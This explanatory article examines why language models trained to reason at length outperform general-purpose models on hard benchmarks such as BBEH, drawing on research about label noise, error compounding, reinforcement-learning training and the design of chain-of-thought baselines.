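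The nine wrong options in each BBEH caption question ranked around 1,000th in their contest. A contest gets about 7,000 entries, so these supposedly unfunny captions are in roughly the top seventh. Because most entries get so few ratings, one of the nine may well be funnier than its rank suggests.

*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well experts predict the crowd's ranking. Five well-known cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts connected with the contest saw pairs of captions, one highly ranked and one ranked about 1,000th. The experts agreed with the crowd 78% of the time on average, and their majority vote did so 84% of the time. Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, had the highest individual score, at 85%.

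On similar pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the crowd 67.3% of the time and o3-mini 60.7%. The larger reasoning model o1 reached 69%, about the same as GPT-4o, so o3-mini's lower score is probably due more to that particular model than to reasoning training in general. Zhou and colleagues gave every model explanations of the jokes that o1-preview, an early version of o1, had written, which may have narrowed the differences.

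These results allow an estimate of how experts would do in BBEH's ten-way choice. A standard method assumes that each caption's apparent funniness follows a bell curve and that the top caption's curve is centred a fixed distance above the others. From accuracy on pairs, this method predicts that GPT-4o would score about 23% with ten options and o3-mini about 17%. Their BBEH scores were 23% and 16%, so the method works well for these two models. It predicts that the average expert would score about 37% and the experts' majority vote about 48%.

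A score near 50% may therefore be the most we can expect from a person on this task. But noise doesn't explain why the models scored only 16% to 23%. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions with the crowd's preferences, its accuracy on new pairs rose to 82.4%, close to the experts' majority vote. The crowd's taste is consistent enough for a model to learn, but GPT-4o had not learned it before this training.

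Faulty descriptions of the cartoons are a smaller problem. BBEH gives models a text description instead of the picture. It draws on the same data as Zhou and colleagues, who found mistakes in 89 of 379 descriptions written by GPT-4o. One described a snake swallowing a calf-like animal as a turtle with a long tongue. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on pairs from 70% to 73%.

**Causation.** Label noise looks like a much better explanation here. BBEH takes 142 of its 200 causal questions from *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which collected 144 short stories from psychology experiments. In one, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. It broke under the weight of both children, but most people say Billy caused it to break, because they tend to blame the person who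 broke a rule.

Nie and colleagues asked 25 people about each story. They labelled a story "yes" if more than 60% of them said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. They labelled 48 stories "yes", 50 "no" and 46 "ambiguous". A model that never answered "ambiguous" could therefore match at most 68% of the labels.

Twenty-five people are too few to place a story reliably in one of these groups. If the public were split exactly in half over a story, a random group of 25 would produce the label "ambiguous" only 77% of the time. If 65% of the public would say yes, the label would be "yes" 63% of the time and "ambiguous" in nearly all other cases. Asking another 25 people could change many labels near the boundaries.

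Seven models, from Gemma 3 27B to o3-mini, scored between 51.5% and 54.5% on Causal Understanding, although their average accuracies on BBEH as a whole ranged from 18.8% to 54.2%. Such similar scores would fit a task whose labels limit how high any model can score, but the models could also share the same weaknesses. Nie and colleagues found that the language models of 2023 weighed factors such as whether someone had broken a rule differently from people. Without a human score on the BBEH version, nobody can tell how much of the missing 46% is due to the labels.

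Label noise is an even less likely explanation for SportQA and Linguini, whose answers don't depend on opinion. SportQA requires a lot of specialist knowledge, and a model that never learned a fact can't recover it by reasoning for longer. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the Linguini result, because the question supplies the examples a solver needs.

The lack of progress on these tasks limits how high BBEH scores can go. If a model matched o3-mini on the bottom six tasks and got every question right on the other 17, its average accuracy would be 83%. Gemma 4 31B scored 74.4% in 2026. If it only matched o3-mini on the bottom six, it must have averaged about 89% on the other 17. Google DeepMind gives only the overall score, so Gemma 4 may have improved on the bottom six as well.

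## Why do models trained to reason at length do better on hard tasks?

Hard reasoning tasks usually take many steps, and one mistake can spoil the answer. A model that writes a long chain of thought can do more calculations in sequence, because it can build on results it has already written down. Training on problems with checkable answers also seems to make models more reliable at each step and better at catching their mistakes. These improvements help far more on long problems than on short ones.

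### Writing steps down allows longer calculations

The leading language models are transformers, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, a transformer passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many successive steps a model can do if it answers straight away. If it writes an intermediate result, it can read that result back in at the first layer and continue from there.

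The swaps in BBEH's Shuffled Objects task are an example. Suppose five people hold books A, B, C, D and E, in that order. If the first and second people swap, the order becomes B A C D E. If the second and fifth then swap, it becomes B E C D A. A model that writes out the new order each time only has to apply one swap to the latest list, whereas a model that answers straight away has to combine all the swaps within its layers, and the number of layers stays the same however many swaps there are.

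*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much a transformer gains from writing steps. Earlier work had shown that, without steps, a transformer can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly the problems that a logic circuit of fixed depth can solve. Researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that tracking swaps among five objects lies outside this class.

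The gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n. If it grows with the logarithm of n, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of possible states. Five books have 120 possible orders, so an automaton with 120 states can track swaps among them. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those a conventional computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of n.

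In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for transformers that, like real ones, round every number to a fixed number of bits. With T written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve. Without written steps, it provably can't track swaps among five objects when the sequence of swaps can be any length. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), such proofs usually have the written tokens record the state of a simple computer, which the transformer runs one step at a time.

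These theorems depend on idealised assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer divides its attention equally among the tokens it selects and ignores the rest, and normalises its internal values in a slightly unusual way. Its numerical precision grows with the length of the text. In Li and colleagues' version, the precision is fixed, but the list of numbers that represents each token gets longer as the input does. Both papers prove that a transformer with the right parameters exists, but not that training would find those parameters.

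Li and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers on four tasks. Three of them, including combining a series of reorderings, probably require many steps in sequence. On these three, models with a chain of thought needed only a few layers, while models without one needed many or failed altogether. So training can find a suitable method, at least for small models with plenty of examples.

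The theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't show whether a particular model will fail at 50 swaps. A network can also use fewer layers by combining swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which would take only six rounds for 64 swaps. A transformer with dozens of layers could in principle track very many swaps without writing anything, even if models rarely learn to do so.

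The theory also explains the benefit of writing steps better than it explains the gap on BBEH. Kazemi and colleagues told every model to think step by step, so GPT-4o could also have written out the order after each swap. GPT-4o scored 14.0% on Shuffled Objects, while o3-mini scored 49.5%. The theory would explain this difference if GPT-4o wrote too few steps for the size of the problem. If it wrote enough, the more likely reason is that it made more mistakes in them.

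### Small errors add up over many steps

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. The table compares a model that gets 99% of steps right with one that gets 99.9% right.

| Steps | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 4.4 |
| 20 | 81.8% | 98.0% | 16.2 |
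| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 53.9 |
| 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 69.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 36.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.7 |

A test with five-step problems would hardly distinguish these models, but one with 100-step problems would put them 54 points apart. A hard variant can therefore reveal a difference that was too small to see on the original test. If the problems get much longer, both models fail and the gap disappears.

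On BBEH's Object Counting task, GPT-4o scored 6.5% and o3-mini 90.0%, a gap that could come from a small difference in accuracy on each step. If each question were a list of 100 objects and any mistake made the answer wrong, GPT-4o would need to handle each object correctly 97.3% of the time to get its score, and o3-mini 99.9% of the time.

There is some evidence of this effect in mathematics. In *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024), a language model wrote questions that each require two different mathematical skills. Models' success rates on these questions were close to the square of their success rates on MATH, the collection of competition problems that supplied the skills. A model that scored 80% on MATH would score about 64% on the new questions. We would expect this if a model had to succeed at two things independently, though the new questions could also be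 harder for other reasons.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how long models can go without a mistake when they already know what to do. Each model was given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

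The researchers first had models answer without any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. Among these, larger models went longer without a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made one within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, so the simple formula overestimated how well they would do. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors they included, the worse the model did on turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect on turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, but they too got worse when some were wrong. The researchers suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow earlier mistakes with more mistakes.

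Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern. But their reasoning from earlier turns was also removed from the conversation, and they didn't refer back to their earlier answers in each new turn, which may be a simpler explanation. Removing the earlier history also helped models not in thinking mode.

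In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly in a single turn at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six words. DeepSeek R1, which DeepSeek built from V3's base model, managed over 100. The limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5.

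If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in every 9,800 additions, compared with one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both would score above 99.5% at adding two numbers, so a short test couldn't distinguish them. But V3 had to answer directly, so the jump from V3 to R1 combines the effects of writing steps and of training. The task is also easier than one in which each step depends on the last, because a model can split a sum into parts and add them in any order.

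### How training can reward checking

Errors add up in this way only if the model doesn't correct them. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten of those mistakes. Its accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%.

DeepSeek did not directly reward R1 for checking its work. It used a method called group relative policy optimisation, which compares several answers to the same problem. In each round, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward, here 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then calculates an advantage for each answer:

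advantage = (answer's reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. The method limits how much the model can change in one round. DeepSeek repeated the process over many problems.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem and checks its work in three of them. Two of those three are right, but only one of the other five is. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8. The average advantage is 0.6 for the three answers with a check and −0.4 for the five without one. Training therefore makes checking more common, although the program scored only the final answers. The same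 would happen with any other habit that made right answers more likely, such as trying a different method after reaching a dead end.

This form of training has little effect on problems that the model almost always solves or never solves. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average and no answer has an advantage. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem will get all eight right in 92% of groups. Most of the learning comes from problems the model solves some of the time, and these are often long or difficult.

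The method also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct answer includes unnecessary steps, training makes those steps more likely too. This may be one reason reasoning models often write more than they need to.

These mechanisms fit most of the task results on BBEH. A model can count a list again or test an arrangement of houses against the clues, and o3-mini gained a lot on such tasks. Models have no comparable way to check whether a caption is funny. These mechanisms don't explain the small gain on Linguini, where a model could test each proposed rule against the examples.

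### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that longer reasoning stops helping once problems become hard enough. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek R1 with V3. The models in each pair are closely related, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of reasoning at length.

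Shojaee and colleagues first compared thinking and non-thinking models on mathematics, allowing both the same total number of tokens. The two did about equally well on MATH, but the thinking models led on the 2024 AIME and by more on the 2025 AIME. The wider gap in 2025 might mean that the newer problems needed more reasoning, or that the models had seen fewer of them in training. People scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the newer problems were not harder. The researchers therefore turned to puzzles whose difficulty they could control.

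One was Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg serves as a spare. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers change places along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The last puzzle, Blocks World, involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

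Each model wrote about 25 solutions for each size of puzzle, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong. On the smallest puzzles, the non-thinking models did at least as well as the thinking models and used fewer tokens. The thinking models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest.

Shojaee and colleagues also extracted the solutions that Claude tried while reasoning. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it usually tried wrong solutions first and found a correct one later. In Tower of Hanoi with five to seven disks, for example, later attempts were somewhat more accurate than earlier ones, but with eight or more disks almost none were correct. This is fairly direct evidence that longer reasoning helps by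 giving a model time to replace a bad attempt. However, Claude sometimes made mistakes when checking its attempts. In one River Crossing puzzle with two pairs, it treated a legal first move as illegal.

Two other results surprised the researchers. As puzzles approached the size at which a model failed completely, the model began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left. Including a method for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt also barely changed the sizes at which models failed. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

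### Length limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. The clearest fault was in River Crossing, where the researchers marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution.

Lawsen also argued that models gave up on Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long. At about ten tokens a move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000, which exceeds the token limit. In someone else's test, a model listed some moves, then wrote that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

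Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper, and their main findings stayed the same. Models had mostly failed even at the solvable River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The researchers also objected that programs for these puzzles are probably common in training data, so writing one does not show that a model can carry out the steps.

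The length limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, because 255 moves take only about 2,600 tokens. At this size, the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 or 50, rather than stopping early. Lawsen's programs do show that models knew how to solve the puzzle, so the failures more likely came from carrying out the method than from finding it.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each puzzle ten times. They divided Tower of Hanoi into stages and asked for only a few moves at a time, so each answer was short, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Dividing the puzzle doesn't reduce the total number of moves the model has to get right.

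The results were very different on River Crossing, where the test included only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four people. It also did well with a boat for two, the kind of puzzle on which the models in the Apple study had failed. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work, so the number of steps is only part of what makes a puzzle hard.

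### Does a sudden collapse mean that reasoning has failed?

A model's score on Tower of Hanoi can fall suddenly even if its accuracy on each move stays the same. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which squares the chance of getting them all right. A score of 80% would fall to 64% with one more disk, then to 41%, 17% and 3% as further disks are added. In Shojaee and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek R1 scored 18% with eight disks. Squaring that gives about 3% with nine, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts, and R1 failed every attempt at nine.

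Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, overlook this point. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and five newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and again found sharp drops as the puzzles got harder. They take a sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching and a gradual one as a sign of following a procedure. But they also note that small errors on each move would produce a sharp drop in Tower of Hanoi. The tests are more useful as evidence that the limits vary by model and by puzzle. For example, GPT-5 Pro did best on logic problems, while only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved Tower of Hanoi at the fourth difficulty level.

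A constant error rate doesn't explain everything in the Apple study either. Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. A model that applied one method equally well at every size would not do this. Shojaee and colleagues also had R1 always choose its most likely next token. It still failed at eight disks, so they concluded that random choices between tokens were not the main cause. That is reasonable, but a model can also make mistakes because its most likely token is wrong.

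Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up over a long text until they push the model to a wrong token. They found that independent errors on each token did not fit their data well, and derived a different formula with two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures how noisy the model is, and the other, q, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to:

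accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If errors were independent and accuracy at length 100 were the same 63%, it would be 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. The new formula therefore predicts that scores stay near perfect for longer and then fall more steeply, which looks more like a collapse.

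Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. For Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and told the model exactly how to choose each move. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, and the formula fitted the results well. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once they made the model follow a fixed method. The Tower of Hanoi result shows that accuracy can collapse on a task that requires almost no problem-solving, but a good fit with two adjustable numbers doesn't prove that attention is the cause.

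If the main problem is reliability, doing each step separately and checking it should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system called a language model repeatedly until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of the others, discarding responses that showed warning signs. It completed the task without a mistake.

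Voting works less well on Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy and measured their errors on each move. In Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move, with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, it got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. Repeating the question doesn't help when a model usually gives the same wrong answer. GPT-5.2 had a similar problem on larger boards, but different models tended to fail on different moves.

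Pushkin and Abbé got better results by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its answers for the next move disagreed. A wrong move often leads to trouble soon, so looking ahead gives the model a chance to notice and correct it. With 12 checkers of each colour, o4-mini solved 16% of the puzzles when it voted on single moves and 56% when it could also look ahead.

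## How much of the gap comes from answer length and test settings?

A model gets no credit for a question if it reaches the length limit before answering, even if its reasoning is good. This mostly hurts reasoning-specialised models and makes their lead look smaller. Their lead also shrinks when the general-purpose model writes out its reasoning, which many models do even when the prompt tells them not to. On the other hand, reasoning-specialised models usually write far more, and most benchmarks score the result without accounting for the extra length.

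### Answers that never arrive

A scoring program marks a response wrong if it can't find a final answer in it. This is called a failed extraction, and it often happens because the model reached its output length limit. Kazemi and colleagues found that even Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, reached the limit on 25% of the questions in one BBEH task. DeepSeek R1 scored below chance on four tasks, mostly for the same reason.

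In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, Seddik and Fard (2026) ran BBEH on five open models and collected eight responses to each question. They were studying whether a model's internal states can stand in for written reasoning, but their figures also show how often each model failed to give a readable answer. The table adds each model's accuracy on the responses with a readable answer.

| Model | Kind | Average accuracy | Harmonic mean | Failed extraction | Accuracy on readable answers | Median length (characters) |
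|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General-purpose | 20.3% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 21% | 2,091 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | Reasoning | 20.2% | 5.3% | 49.6% | 40% | 17,043 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Reasoning | 19.1% | 4.0% | 58.3% | 46% | 19,316 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | Reasoning | 17.2% | 5.5% | 34.9% | 26% | 7,458 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General-purpose | 7.9% | 3.1% | 42.9% | 14% | 2,076 |

The reasoning models did not beat Llama 3.3 70B on average accuracy, and they were behind it on harmonic mean. But when GPT-OSS gave a readable answer, it was right 46% of the time, more than twice as often as Llama 3.3 70B.

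The 46% is too high, because a model is more likely to finish its response when the question is easier. With enough room to finish every response, GPT-OSS would probably have scored between 19% and 46%. It would have overtaken Llama 3.3 70B if just over 2% of its failed responses had been right.

More attempts hardly helped GPT-OSS. At least one of its eight responses was right on 20.8% of the questions, barely more than its 19.1% average for a single response, so it seems to have failed on the same questions each time. This doesn't show whether a fresh attempt would have worked, because Seddik and Fard generated the responses with beam search, which keeps the most likely continuations and often produces near-copies. GPT-OSS's eight responses differed in meaning on only about 1% of the questions.

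Some responses reached the models' length limit. More than half of GPT-OSS's responses failed. If most of those failures were unfinished, the median response, at about 19,000 characters, was also unfinished, and the limit would be very roughly 5,000 to 8,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens in their puzzle tests.

Length may not explain every failure. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 43% of its responses, although its median response was short. The failed responses could still have been very long, since a short median doesn't rule that out, but the model may also have put its answers in a form that the program couldn't read.

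The distilled Qwen model's harmonic mean of 5.5% was close to the 5.2% that Kazemi and colleagues measured. Seddik and Fard see this as a sign that their setup reproduces the original one. If so, failed extractions probably lowered the original score too, and the length limit may partly explain why this model was found to do no better than Gemma 3 27B.

Failed extractions can also distort a comparison in the other direction, by lowering a model's score when it answers without reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model to give only its final answer, in a box marked by a formatting command. On GSM8K, the model left out the box in 81% of its responses. A strict scoring program would mark all of these wrong, making the benefit of reasoning look very large.

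The researchers therefore also used a more lenient program that accepted correct answers in the wrong format. People checked 215 responses that only the lenient program had accepted and judged 98.1% of them correct.

### What counts as answering without reasoning?

GPT-4o and o3-mini differ in more than their reasoning training, so a gap between them may have several causes. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing one model with and without reasoning. The test without reasoning is the baseline, but many models don't answer directly even when asked to. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from writing out its reasoning in the baseline.

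They measured the effect with 36 models, each of which answered the same questions under three conditions:

- **Chain of thought:** the prompt told the model to think step by step.
- **Requested baseline:** the prompt asked for the final answer without any working.
- **Forced baseline:** the researchers wrote the start of the answer into the model's own reply and let it add at most 16 tokens.

The researchers tested 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, six larger open models, and Alibaba's flagship Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off. The questions came from GSM8K, BBH and MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Because small changes in a prompt can change a score, they averaged each model's results over 24 versions of the prompt.

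One question asks what number to multiply 10 by to get the same result as dividing it by 2/3. When asked for the answer alone, one Qwen model still explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and correctly answered 3/2. In the forced baseline, it wrote 10 × 3/2, which is wrong. It used the correct reciprocal but evidently misinterpreted the question.

When asked for the answer alone, the 29 smaller models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the questions in each maths test and 32% of those in BBH. Some of the extra text only restated the question. In a sample of 2,525 responses, a language model labelled 68% of the long ones on MATH-500 as containing a reasoning step, along with 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BBH, but at most 1% of the short ones.

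Long answers were also more accurate. When models gave a long answer to a MATH-500 question, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% on the same questions in the forced baseline and 46.9% with a chain of thought. Reasoning without being asked therefore gave them about 70% of the gain from the forced baseline to chain of thought.

Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models on both maths tests, shows how much the baseline can matter.

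| Test | Long answers in the requested baseline | Gain over the requested baseline | Gain over the forced baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79% | 2.7 points | 16.0 points |
| BBH | 39% | 8.0 points | 16.2 points |
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 points | 6.1 points |

Someone who saw only the 2.7 points might conclude that reasoning barely helps this model with competition maths. A simple calculation explains most of the difference. Let C be the model's accuracy with a chain of thought, F its accuracy in the forced baseline, and w the share of long answers in the requested baseline. If long answers are as accurate as a chain of thought and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, then:

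requested accuracy = w × C + (1 − w) × F

gain over requested baseline = (1 − w) × (C − F)

On MATH-500, C − F was 16.0 points and w was 0.79, so the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7. The formula worked less well on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many of the answers are long names, so a long answer often contained no reasoning.

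The baseline also affects which models seem to benefit most. Ariel and colleagues compared the 29 smaller models in pairs, and in about a fifth of the pairs, switching the baseline changed which model gained more. Among eight models with a built-in thinking mode, seven of them from the Qwen family, it did so in 11 of 28 pairs on GSM8K.

The choice of baseline can reverse a general conclusion. On GSM8K, a model that scored 10 points higher without a chain of thought tended to gain 3.2 points less from using one when measured against the requested baseline, but 3.4 points more against the forced baseline. On MATH-500, the same 10-point difference went with an extra gain of only 0.3 points against the requested baseline and 10.7 against the forced one. Claims that reasoning helps weaker models most may therefore partly reflect how often stronger models reason without being asked.

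Size alone doesn't predict how often a model gives long answers. On GSM8K, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave long answers to 41% of questions, and one with 8 billion did so for 27%. The largest Mistral model, with 675 billion, never did.

### Choosing a baseline

Ariel and colleagues tried six ways of asking for the final answer on GSM8K. Every answer was long when the prompt didn't mention showing working, and a third were still long when the prompt banned it under any circumstances. The forced baseline was much more stable, with accuracy between 22.8% and 25.1% across all six prompts.

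However, the forced baseline can overstate the benefit of reasoning, because starting a model's reply and then cutting it short may confuse the model as well as prevent it from reasoning. The requested baseline is more useful to someone who plans to ask a model for short answers and wants to know what a chain of thought would add, but it is a poor measure of how much the model depends on written reasoning.

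Models asked for a direct answer are more likely to give one when the prompt includes examples. When Ariel and colleagues put five solved questions with bare answers before the real one, the share of long answers on GSM8K fell from 44% to 4%. Suzgun's team had used similar examples to get direct answers in the original BBH tests, so hidden reasoning in those answers is unlikely to have shrunk the large gains from chain of thought that the team reported in 2022.

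GPT-4o also wrote out its reasoning in the BBEH tests, so its score already includes any gain from doing so. If it had answered directly, o3-mini's 32-point lead would almost certainly have been larger.

### Models that keep reasoning with thinking off

Turning off a model's thinking mode removes only the separate reasoning section, and the model can still reason in its ordinary answer. Comparing a model's results with the mode on and off is therefore a less clean test than it appears.

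In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They tested three Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and open-ended maths problems. They used GPT-5.5 to check whether the text before each final answer contained a step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Five people labelled 402 of the same texts, and their labels matched GPT-5.5's 98.8% of the time on average.

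The researchers tried to stop the reasoning by switching thinking off, then adding a strict instruction to answer directly without reasoning. With four of the models, they also prefilled the answer by writing its opening into the model's reply, much as Ariel and colleagues did. The accuracies in the table are averages for those four models.

| Kind of question | Responses with inference, thinking off | Responses with inference, strict instruction | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, prefilled answer |
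|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.2% | 0.1% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended maths | 99.7% | 62.0% | 83.8% | 32.8% |

On open-ended maths, the models almost always reasoned in their answers even with thinking off. Comparing thinking on and off on these problems therefore measures the benefit of long reasoning over shorter reasoning, as BBEH's comparison of its two kinds of model did. On yes/no questions, the models mostly answered directly when thinking was off.

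The strict instruction reduced accuracy on open-ended maths by about 15 points in the models that allow thinking to be fully disabled. It barely changed accuracy on yes/no questions and changed it only modestly on multiple choice, although it removed most of the remaining written reasoning. These models apparently didn't need written steps for many questions of these two types.

Prefilling the answer reduced accuracy on open-ended maths by 51 points. Part of this loss may come from the format, because Lei and colleagues counted only the first boxed answer, even if the model later corrected it, and some models left the box empty or unclosed. But the loss was so large that written steps must have contributed a great deal to the models' scores with thinking off.

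Maths problems differ from yes/no questions in subject as well as format, so the researchers also compared formats using the same questions. They took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, rewrote them as yes/no and open-ended questions, and ran Qwen3-32B on them with thinking off. In one question, a rectangle is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. The multiple-choice version asks for the area and lists four values, the yes/no version asks whether the area is 50, and the open-ended version asks for the area without listing any options.

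With the original options, Qwen3-32B wrote at least one step of inference on 87% of the questions, and its accuracy was 77.8%. In the yes/no version, it did so on 37% of the questions, and its accuracy was 78.9%. That score is less impressive than it looks because guessing would earn about half the marks. In the open-ended version, it wrote at least one step on 90% of the questions, and its accuracy was 52.6%. A model is more likely to reason when it has to produce an answer than when it only has to check one.

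Results with thinking off therefore aren't comparable across benchmarks. Thinking may seem to add little on a maths test because the model reasons even with thinking off, and on a yes/no test because the questions don't need reasoning.

### Where thinking raises or lowers scores

Even before models had a thinking mode, written reasoning helped more on some kinds of task than others. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Zayne Sprague and colleagues, covered more than 100 papers on chain-of-thought prompting. On average, a chain of thought raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic reasoning, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic, but by less than one point on other tasks.

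Some of these figures may be too low because many published comparisons didn't restrict what models wrote, so the models could reason in the baseline too. But this is unlikely to explain the difference between subjects. In tests by Lei and colleagues, models that were supposed to answer directly reasoned most on maths, so the gains in maths are the most likely to be too low.

Recent results with thinking modes partly fit this pattern. The largest gains come from formal specification, in which a model adds mathematical conditions to a program so that a verification tool can prove something about it. For a program with a loop, the model has to state a condition that stays true each time the loop repeats. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 630 C programs for this task in *LiveFMBench*.

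Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score from 6.3% to 27.4% when it had five attempts at each program and needed to succeed only once. All the models that Xu and colleagues compared did better with thinking on, with relative gains of 19% to 2,466%. The largest gain sounds more dramatic than it is because that model must have started below 4%, since a higher start would have put its final score above 100%.

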